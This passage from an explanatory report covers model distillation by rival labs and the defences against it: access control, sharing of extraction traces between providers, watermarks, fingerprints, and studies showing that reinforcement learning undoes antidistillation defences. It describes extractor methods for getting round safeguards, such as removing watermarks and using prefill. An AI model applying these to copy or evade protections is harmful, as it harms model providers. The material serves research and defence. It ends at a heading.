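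This is what one would expect if restricted release works, because thousands of false accounts are useless when the provider picks its customers by name. Someone may instead have tried without Anthropic noticing, although that seems less likely with a small group of users than with millions.

A bigger difficulty is that extractors had little reason to target Mythos 5. It is the same model as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lifted some safeguards, and Fable 5 was on general sale for most of the summer. An extractor who wanted programming or general reasoning ability could get nearly all of it from Fable 5. Only the restricted subjects, such as hacking, would have made Mythos 5 worth the extra trouble. The absence of attempts on Mythos 5 may therefore mean that it was too well guarded, or only that an easier source was available.

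Zhipu's behaviour is limited evidence for controlling access. It first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, a restricted subject. Anthropic says that the safeguards degraded the attack until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. So extractors can be deterred, and they respond by choosing a less protected model. But Fable was open to anyone, and the restriction on its answers deterred Zhipu. Nobody has yet reported that an extractor sought a capability available only from a withheld model and was refused access.

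Restricted release also weakens as more users gain access. Anthropic has said it is extending Project Glasswing, the programme through which it first released Mythos 5, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Each has employees and credentials that an extractor could target.

### Comparing notes between providers

Providers have reason to share what they know because Zhipu moved from one company's model to another's. In the same campaign, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from the other laboratory's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, so each provider could see only half of the operation. If one provider shares technical traces such as network addresses, the other can look for the same operators among its own accounts. In the earlier formula, this means that detection by one provider shortens the life of accounts at all of them.

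Anthropic said in February that it was sharing such indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Kratsios's memo promised government help, and according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House plans to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and help them coordinate. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would worry China's laboratories much.

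The September advisory went further. The NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and assert that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and not a supplement to it. They also say that the Chinese government is probably aware of it. They recommend that American AI companies take three actions immediately:

- Detect abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs to watch include heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
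- Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillation, so that the data is worth less to the extractor.
- Share intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access to many models, so that a campaign spread over all of them becomes visible.

The third measure, sharing information between companies, is the most clearly useful, because the agencies describe extractors who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. It also places little burden on customers, as long as the companies share traces of extraction campaigns and not people's conversations.

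The second is a form of output restriction, and it depends on how accurately a provider can identify extractors by their queries. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and never know. Anthropic has already had to apologise for secretly weakening some of Fable 5's answers, and the advisory recommends something very similar.

### What the accused companies answer

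The exchange and account counts come from the company that was attacked, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators. This is a reasonable basis for an attribution, but readers can't verify it.

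Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) offers some independent support for the general accusation, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's totals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

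Alibaba didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. After Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build its new model Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X in July. He pointed out that Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had come out about two weeks apart, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that copyright doesn't protect a model's output.

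China's Ministry of Commerce says that the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the ministry's reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Like Xian's joke, the reply came before Anthropic's September report and the joint advisory.

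Xian's dates are slightly off. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, Anthropic withdrew it about three days later, and it returned at the start of July. That still leaves less than three weeks of access before Kimi K3 appeared, which is far too short to train a leading model from scratch but could be long enough to collect replies and use them in the last stage of training. Xian also doesn't address the older Claude models that Moonshot could have queried for much longer.

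The advisory agrees with Kratsios, stating that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report is less consistent with this claim, since it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

The advisory also contains at least one muddle. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but anyone can download that model's weights, so no access rule could have stopped Moonshot from using it.

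Neither account of Kimi K3 is encouraging for ordinary access control. If the agencies are right, a determined company collected valuable data in a few weeks of general sale, despite regional limits, identity checks and bans. If Xian is right, Moonshot built a leading model without Fable 5, so blocking its access would not have prevented that.

### Who bears the cost

Extractors use stolen credit cards and API keys, so the owners may have to pay some of the extraction costs. A rate limit helps these victims by capping how much a thief can spend in a day.

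Verification is hardest on people who are new or hard to classify. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks for students, start-ups and independent security researchers, who often have the least paperwork to show. A person in an unsupported country who only wants help with homework can't get access by proving who they are, because the proof would confirm where they are. Someone whose connection only appears to come from such a country may have to provide an identity document.

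Providers can also give newer accounts fewer features. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has barred new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because extractors used such edits to expose the reasoning. Developers with newer accounts can't make these edits even if they have a good reason to.

The brief withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how disruptive a strict access rule can be. On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, citing national security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of July that global access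 had returned.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. Such controls would be far more intrusive than asking for a payment card and an e-mail address. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

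Longer-lasting restrictions favour organisations that a provider already knows. A large infrastructure company can use Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems, while a small software firm that isn't on the list has to send the same request to Fable 5, which passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic makes a serious argument for accepting this in biology. In its September report, it describes researchers whose work on toxins could lead to medicines or to weapons, and concludes that no filter can reliably infer their intentions from their questions. It argues that only a programme for trusted users can safely offer the strongest biological capabilities. But the provider then has to decide whom to trust, and a capable scientist at an obscure institution may wait a long time for an answer.

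## The case for detecting reuse

Structural safeguards, output restriction and access control all have to work before an extractor has collected enough replies to make a copy. Once a copy exists, banning more accounts won't undo it, but the provider can still test the copy for traces of its own model.

Supporters of reuse detection argue that proof of copying is worth having even when nobody could have prevented it. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and others forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so proof could support a claim for breach of contract. It could also give a government grounds for sanctions, and an extractor who expected exposure might never start. Customers keep their full answers and don't have to prove who they are. The provider also doesn't need to notice the extraction while it happens. In the Meta paper *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar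 and colleagues (2026) point out that extractors spread their queries over so many accounts and resellers that no single stream looks suspicious. But the replies all end up in one student model, where a test might find them.

### A secret preference for some tokens

The usual way to leave a trace is to watermark the text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, then slightly raises the logits of the selected tokens. If the selection includes "Thus" but not "So", the model will start a new line of working with "Thus" a little more often than it otherwise would. The selection changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader sees no pattern.

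Somebody with the key can count the favoured tokens. If the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, and a text of T tokens contains G favoured ones, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of favoured tokens lies above what chance would produce. With a favoured share of 0.25, an unmarked text of 10,000 tokens should contain about 2,500 favoured ones. A count of 2,600 gives a z of about 2.3, which chance alone would reach or exceed about once in a hundred texts. A preference too faint to notice becomes strong evidence in a long enough text. A count of 26,000 in 100,000 tokens is the same 26%, but z is about 7.3, which chance alone would reach or exceed less than once in a trillion texts.

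Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to make the random choice among likely tokens. Anthropic adopted a version of it in August. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random, but somebody who knows the digits can recognise the game. The mark is sparse where the model has little choice of words, as in facts and most code, and code is one of the things extractors most want.

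Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its explanation doesn't mention distillation. But the watermark now covers a lot of text that an extractor might collect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those sold through other companies' clouds.

### What a student inherits

A student trained on watermarked text can pick up the teacher's secret preference. Sander and colleagues showed this in 2024 and called such text "radioactive". Later work has examined how strong the inherited signal is and how easily it disappears.

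Pan, Liu and colleagues (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher model. They then had the trained model write about unrelated material and tested the output for the watermark. The table gives the median p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong.

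| Preceding tokens the key uses | Student text tested | Favoured tokens | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 tokens | $9\times10^{-29}$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| One | 10,000 tokens | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $7\times10^{-11}$ |
| Two | 1 million tokens | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| Three | 1 million tokens | 0.14 | 0.64 |

When the key uses no preceding tokens, the student only has to learn one fixed preference, which can be detected in a page or two of its writing. When the key uses two or three, the student has to learn a separate preference for every combination, and most combinations are too rare in the training data to have a detectable effect. Anthropic says Claude's watermark depends on "a few words that come before". If that means two or more tokens, counting may well find nothing in a student of Claude.

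Chang and colleagues found a way to detect fainter signals. They take a small, innocent model as a probe and compute the direction in which training on the suspect's answers would move its weights. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key, and with text that it wrote under 999 decoy keys it has never used with customers. Next they remove the directions that 43 unrelated models have in common, which mostly reflect the task and ordinary language. Finally they rank the keys by how closely each one's direction matches the suspect's. The p-value is

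$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{decoys that match at least as well as the real key}\}}{1000}.$$

If the real key matches better than every decoy, p is 0.001, and if four decoys match at least as well, p is 0.005. For a model that does not reuse the protected one, the real key is just another random key, so it ranks first only one time in a thousand.

The test covered 1,200 students of 24 designs, each trained on 1,900 mathematics traces from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of the students when the key used one preceding token, while counting detected 29%. With three preceding tokens, the method detected 45% and counting detected 1.3%. In a smaller test that used SynthID-Text with three preceding tokens, the method detected 78%. The students it missed had mostly failed to learn the mathematics, so they posed little threat to the teacher's owner.

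The test needs only the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions. Preparing the decoys takes about 450 GPU hours, after which testing each suspect takes less than two. The tester has to guess which capability the extractor wanted to copy. Chang and colleagues detected 5% of student models trained on mathematics when they tested them on programming questions, at a threshold where chance gives 1%. On general chat, they detected 1%, no better than chance.

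### Choosing tokens the student will learn

An ordinary watermark doesn't account for how student models learn. It favours rare tokens as much as common ones, even though the student may never write the rare ones. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to fix this. It steers the teacher towards tokens that would strengthen a student's preference for the favoured set, rather than tokens that would harm the student.

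A proxy student again stands in for the real one. If q is the probability that the proxy gives each token v, and S is the favoured set, the adjustment is

$$\Delta_v=q_v\big(\mathbf 1[v\in S]-L\big),\qquad L=\sum_{u\in S}q_u .$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other. Suppose the proxy gives "So" 50%, "Thus" 30%, "Now" 19% and "Ergo" 1%, and the favoured tokens are "So" and "Ergo". L is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. "So" gets an adjustment of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, while "Ergo" gets only about 0.005. "Thus" gets −0.153 and "Now" gets about −0.097. An ordinary watermark would raise "So" and "Ergo" equally, so the teacher would produce "Ergo" more often for very little gain.

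To test a suspect, the provider gives it many fragments of the teacher's text and measures how often its next token is a favoured one. With open weights, the provider can compute the probabilities exactly. Otherwise it samples one token after each fragment, which requires an interface that will continue a text from the middle. If the observed share is g over n fragments, a cautious p-value is

$$p=\exp\!\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big).$$

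Xu and colleagues favour half the vocabulary. A share of 52% over 10,000 fragments therefore gives exp(−8), or about one in 3,000.

In the most realistic comparison, the student belonged to a different model family from the proxy, and the tester could only sample tokens. The researchers trained 100 students on fingerprinted text and 100 on ordinary text from the same teacher. The fingerprint identified 55% of the students trained on fingerprinted text, at a threshold that flagged none of the others. An ordinary watermark that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about as much identified 24%.

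At this setting the teacher solved 67% of the GSM8K school math problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Hardly any provider would accept such a loss of accuracy for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only traffic they already suspect. The provider then has to notice the extractor first, which reuse detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting can leave a much more obvious mark. In the rewritten traces, they planted a meaningless association, such as "x137 = 666", that no model would produce without training on them. Five queries were usually enough to identify a student model. A judge could follow that evidence without statistics, but an extractor who reads the data may find the planted text and delete it.

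### Marks in the weights

Text watermarks don't help against weight theft, because the thief doesn't train on the provider's text. Two older methods mark the model itself. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues trained a model so that a secret calculation on its weights produces a chosen string of bits. In 2018, Adi and colleagues trained a model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs.

The first method needs the suspect model's weights, but it can give very strong evidence. Suppose the string has 64 bits, and an unrelated model's weights match each bit with probability one half. All 64 bits would then match by chance in about one in 18 quintillion unrelated models. If a thief's retraining flips eight bits, the remaining match is still convincing, because only about one in 3.6 billion unrelated models would match 56 or more. The second method needs only query access to the suspect model.

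Chang and colleagues note that both methods assume the suspect model is the one the owner marked. A distilled student has its own weights, so the secret calculation gives random bits. The peculiar answers don't carry over either, unless the extractor happens to collect some of them.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) describes a mark that a teacher model acquires in training and its students inherit. Every marked teacher and matching student reached the lowest p-value the test can give, 0.0005, and the test flagged no unmarked models. But the tester needs the suspect model's logits or internal features, which a rival with a hosted model would be unlikely to provide.

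### Copies that predate the mark

Anthropic announced its watermark in August, about a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A watermark test therefore can't settle whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5. The accusers would need a test that works on unmarked text.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, propose a test for whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher. They train two groups of models for comparison, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers, then measure how well each model and the suspect predict the teacher's reasoning. The suspect's result should resemble one group or the other. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%, but the experiments covered only one teacher and one student design. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that picks the true teacher from a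 list of candidates. If the true teacher is not on the list, the method could wrongly identify the closest candidate as the teacher.

Both methods depend on the probability the suspect model assigns to particular texts, so they suit open-weight models best. They are also easier to dispute than evidence based on a secret key, because two models may resemble each other after learning from the same public data. An independently built model would not be expected to share a preference that depends on the key.

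The table compares the tests. The rates come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which test is better.

| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect | Copies detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting favoured tokens, as Chang and colleagues ran it | Answers | 29% | 0.1% |
| Decoy keys (Chang and colleagues) | Answers | 79% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary watermark, as Xu and colleagues ran it | Next tokens after chosen fragments | 24% | 0 of 100 |
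| Antidistillation fingerprint (Xu and colleagues) | Next tokens after chosen fragments | 55% | 0 of 100 |
| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | Token probabilities | 100% | 2% |

### How often an innocent model fails

Even at a threshold of 1%, a provider that tests 100 innocent models will falsely accuse one of them on average. The chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

When copies are rare, a larger share of accusations are false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models on the market are copies. At the 1% threshold, Chang and colleagues' test detects 86% of copies, so it would find eight or nine of the ten. It would also flag about ten models that are not copies, so more than half of the accusations would be false. At the 0.1% threshold, it would find about eight copies and wrongly flag about one model. A provider therefore needs a much stricter threshold when it searches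 the whole market than when it tests a single company it already has reason to suspect.

A small experiment can't show that a test is safe, even if the test produces no false alarms. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* reports none among ten independently trained models, but notes that the true rate could still be as high as 25.89%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 3% for the 100 innocent students in Xu and colleagues' experiment. However, their p-value formula also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the experiment.

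Such guarantees hold on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for a long time. Chang and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on innocent models at a 5% threshold. The typical key gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, and the worst about 25% of the time. Chance explains part of the worst key's rate, since even with a perfect test the worst of 1,000 keys could reach about 13.5% on so few models. A provider can reduce the problem by trying its key on models it knows are innocent before using it.

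Even a correct result proves only that the suspect trained on text with the provider's mark. Customers publish a lot of Claude's writing, and a developer might have gathered it from the web or bought it in a data set without agreeing to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, so the provider would still need account records to show who collected the text. The decoy-key test's weakness helps here, because a few stray pages of Claude's writing probably wouldn't trigger it. With a key that used three preceding tokens, the test performed no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces were marked.

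### How the signal fades

That weakness also helps an extractor who mixes text from several sources. Detection by decoy keys exceeded 90% only when at least three quarters of the traces were marked. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint also weakened as they diluted the marked text.

Rewriting the text before training weakens the signal too. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with favoured tokens and a key that used one preceding token, ordinary paraphrasing raised the p-value from $4\times10^{-28}$ to 0.002 on 10,000 tokens. With 30,000 tokens the p-value fell to $10^{-7}$, so a tester with more text could still find the student. Methods aimed specifically at the watermark reduced the signal to about the level of an unmarked model, and one of them left the student's benchmark scores about as high as before. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark.

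Further training can hide the signal even when the extractor doesn't know about it. Chang and colleagues trained their student models further on unmarked reasoning traces, and detection at the 1% threshold fell from 100% to 1%. After further training on multilingual mathematics, it fell to 16%. These models also improved at school mathematics, by 4.8 and 7.0 points. Neither RL nor the mild compression that developers use to make models cheaper to run had such an effect on detection.

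The mark was still in the students' weights. A test that could read the weights detected 82% and 97% of the same students, though it also used the extractor's own training data, which a provider would rarely have. Reuse detection is therefore more promising against developers who publish their weights, as Alibaba does with many Qwen models, than against those who keep them private. It can't detect reuse by a developer who never releases the model at all. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, makes the general point that a provider has to find a suspicious model or its outputs before it can run a test.

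### What proof has led to

No lawsuit, sanction or contract action appears to have rested on a watermark or fingerprint test so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic's June letter accusing Alibaba relied on counts of accounts and exchanges. Elon Musk's admission in court about xAI, the clearest public confirmation of distillation between rivals, didn't depend on a statistical test.

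American sanctions have had other grounds. In November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on its Entity List, so exporters now need a licence to send it advanced chips. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as the suspected diversion of such chips to China. Earlier in the year, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomatic concerns can evidently stop a sanction that officials have already approved, and stronger statistical evidence of reuse wouldn't change that.

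In court, a positive test would help with only part of a provider's case. It wouldn't show that the distiller used false identities or evaded bans, which Sokhansanj considers the clearest breaches of the law. It would be more useful in a contract dispute with a known customer who denies training on the outputs. A defendant might also admit the distillation but deny that it was wrong. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, already takes a similar position. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that distillation is a common technique across the industry.

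Detecting copies won't deter copying unless detection is likely enough to lead to a penalty. Suppose distillation saves a company $50 million and a sanction would cost it $500 million. If a test detects 79% of copies but only 1% of detections lead to a sanction, the expected penalty is just under $4 million, so copying is still profitable. If 20% of detections led to a sanction, the expected penalty would be $79 million, which is more than the company would save by copying.

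There is no sign yet that the prospect of a positive test has stopped anyone, although some penalties would certainly hurt. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The best-known case of restraint is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan (2026) notes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the ban came years before the United States threatened sanctions. It also came before Sander and colleagues had shown that a student language model can inherit a watermark.

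## Whether useful outputs give the capability away

Every form of output restriction assumes that a provider can make replies much worse for training while keeping them useful to customers. If that is wrong, output restriction can give only limited protection. A provider that wants more would have to keep extractors from getting the replies at all, or find a structural safeguard that works even when extractors have the replies.

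Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption most directly in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that earlier researchers tested the student straight after distillation, as if the extractor would stop training there. Anthropic did the same in its August test of its own summaries. A company building a leading model would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, which may restore whatever the student lost to the defense.

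### Why an extractor adds RL

Javaheri and colleagues trained small open models on the same questions by distillation from a stronger teacher, by RL, or by distillation followed by RL. The RL rewarded correct final answers, which software can check. The scores below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, a set about as hard as MATH-500.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
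|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

RL beat distillation for all five students, and the combination beat both. Among larger models, the only exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which often wrote programs and made up their output, a behaviour that RL reinforced and distillation eliminated.

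The combination works because RL can only reinforce right answers that the student sometimes produces. Suppose the student makes eight attempts at a question and has a probability p of success each time. The chance that RL has at least one success to reinforce is

$$1-(1-p)^8 .$$

If p is 0.1%, that chance is 0.8%, and the student learns almost nothing from the question. If distillation raises p to 20%, the chance is 83%. A defence that cuts p to 10% still leaves a chance of 57%, and the student can improve from there by practice. To hold the student back lastingly, a defence has to keep p close to zero on hard problems.

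The measurements fit this account. RL improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation did more to increase the share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts.

Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the divergence that each method reduces. Distillation reduces D(p_T ‖ p_S), which heavily penalises a student for neglecting anything the teacher does. RL, with a common extra term that rewards variety, reduces

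$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(y)\propto e^{\alpha r(y)},$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p* is an ideal teacher that favours correct answers, more strongly as α grows. Suppose a perfect teacher finds greatest common divisors by repeated division half the time and by factorising the other half. One student uses each method 40% of the time and makes mistakes in the remaining 20%. Another divides 99% of the time, factorises 1% of the time and is always right. The distillation divergence is 0.22 for the first student and 1.61 for the second, so distillation favours the one that makes mistakes. RL favours the one that is always right. Distillation followed by RL gives a student several methods and then trains away the errors.

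### Antidistillation sampling after RL

The first defence in the study was antidistillation sampling, which steers a teacher towards tokens that should harm a student. Javaheri and colleagues used a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They repeated the tests at the two weaker strengths with a Llama student and a larger teacher.

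| Student's training data | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended teacher | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

At the 30% setting, the Qwen student was 7.3 points behind the undefended teacher's student before RL and slightly ahead after it. Only the 86% setting did lasting harm to the student, and no customer would pay for the teacher at that setting.

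This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. RL alone brought the Qwen student to 40.3%, so distilling from the undefended teacher added only 0.3 points, and the defence had almost no gain to remove. Qwen2.5 models are also a poor choice for such a test because they can improve under RL even when the rewards are spurious.

With Llama, the damage lasted. The undefended teacher added 3.6 points to what RL achieved alone, while students of the defended teacher finished 5.6 and 6.5 points behind the undefended teacher's student. They also finished below RL alone, so an extractor would have done better using RL without the defended teacher's replies. This last comparison is rough because the RL-only score appears to come from a run on easier questions. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher.

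Their stronger objection is that the defence also degrades the teacher. Settings mild enough to spare the teacher did not hurt the Llama student, even before RL. The student's performance began to fall at about the point where the teacher lost 10% of its own, which they think is already too much for a provider to accept.

### What summaries leave in

Customers lose far less when they get reasoning summaries in place of full traces. Javaheri and colleagues tested the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using a Llama student with 3 billion parameters. After RL, the student gained about as much from what Claude's and GPT's summaries and answers revealed as from their full hidden traces. Students trained on the full traces averaged 29.1% for Claude and 28.8% for GPT, compared with 24.3% for RL alone. The comparison wasn't possible for Gemini because Google had already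 fixed the weakness that exposed its full traces. All three providers received the results before publication.

A parallel experiment with an open teacher gives more detail. "Harder tests" is the average of MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

| Student | GSM8K | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 40.7% | 16.1% |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7% | 21.5% |
| Summaries, then RL | 36.7% | 21.8% |

Before RL, the student that relied on summaries trailed by about five points on average. RL closed the gap on the harder tests but left a large one on GSM8K, where this student did worse than with RL alone. A second round of distillation and RL on harder questions removed the GSM8K deficit but opened a gap of about two points on the harder tests. So the summaries left out something, but little of what the student needed for hard problems.

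Using the summaries also takes the extractor some effort, since students trained directly on them ended up no better than with RL alone. But the benefit came from the information in the summaries, because a control that went through the same preparation without them gained nothing.

The questions were short, however, and that matters a great deal. In one of them, Cory has three apples, two oranges and two bananas and eats one piece of fruit a day, and the task is to count the possible orders. The solution is

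$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!}=210 .$$

GPT-5 mini's ordinary answer and Claude's summary both include this calculation, so a hidden trace can add very little. At the standard setting, half of Claude's traces in the study were about 175 tokens or shorter, and a summary of such a short trace can keep nearly everything. A summary of a 20,000-token trace has to leave out most of the checks and abandoned attempts, which may be what a student model needs to learn a long task. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to carry over to long programming jobs, where the model produces many intermediate outputs, but they tested only mathematics and student models of up to 3 billion parameters.

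Anthropic's August test, which ai.rud.is describes, has the opposite weakness. It covered long agentic tasks but stopped before RL. Nobody has published a test that includes both long agentic tasks and RL.

Javaheri and colleagues also make a general argument that doesn't depend on their small models. A mathematician who asks for the steps of a proof and an extractor who wants to train a student model on proofs need the same text. Leaving out steps harms both, and customers would move to a competitor whose model shows them. This argument is convincing when customers are paying partly for the working, as in a proof, a worked solution or a program. It is less convincing for a long hidden trace that most customers would never read.

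RL also needs a way to score the student's attempts. Software can check a sum or run a program against tests, but it can't reliably tell good legal advice from bad. In fields like law, an extractor may find it harder to repair a poor start with RL, and restricted outputs might do more lasting harm to the student.

### What the extractor may spend

Even without RL, a defence can look strong or useless depending on what the test allows the extractor to do. Libon and colleagues describe an extractor by its query budget Q (the number of requests it can make), its data budget D (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface profile P (what customers can send and what they get back). Q and D are separate because good prompts take effort to write, whereas resending a prompt uses only another request.

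A re-examination of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 GSM8K questions, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. The original evaluation assumed an extractor that sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. The defence did well against that extractor: the student lost about 40% of its accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. At the stronger settings, the student did worse than with no distillation.

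That last result disappeared once the extractor did some basic cleaning of the text on its own computers, which no provider can prevent. Doubling the query budget then returned the student almost to normal at the three weakest of the five settings. Prefill, an interface feature that lets a customer supply the start of the model's reply, added about five more points. With prefill and a larger budget, the student recovered almost completely at every setting. DeepSeek's interface offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defence would protect Anthropic's newer models better than DeepSeek's.

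How large a query budget is fair? Libon and colleagues propose to work it out from the harm that the defence does to honest customers. If N is the number of attempts a customer needs to get a correct answer, the extractor gets

$$Q=D\cdot\mathbb{E}[N].$$

Suppose a defended teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent. A customer then needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average to get a right answer, so an extractor with 5,231 questions is allowed about 7,470 requests. A stronger defence causes more wrong answers, which raises this allowance. At the stronger settings, the allowance is estimated to restore nearly all of the student's accuracy.

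The calculation is a strong objection to any defence that makes the teacher less accurate. It does not apply to summaries, which leave the answers unchanged. Like RL, it also depends on the extractor being able to recognise a wrong answer.

Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest in which the provider moves first and the extractor responds. In outline, the provider looks for

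$$\min_{T:\,U(T)\ge u}\;\max_{S}\;\mathrm{Cap}(S,T),$$

the teacher behaviour T that leaves the best possible student S with the least capability, while the usefulness U of the outputs stays above a floor u. Earlier tests left out the maximum and measured one student that did not respond to the defence. When the student adapted, it recovered substantially more capability on GSM8K and MATH. Much of the apparent advantage of expensive defences over PoE, a far cheaper one, also disappeared.

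Adaptation doesn't always succeed. Both of the adaptive extractors that Ma and colleagues tried against their trace rewriting did worse than a naive one. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style and structure of the traces, and the effect on students persisted after the traces were paraphrased with DIPPER, a tool that rewrites whole paragraphs and reorders sentences. But DIPPER is a weak test compared with the language models that a well-funded extractor could use.

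### Lower bounds on a student's error

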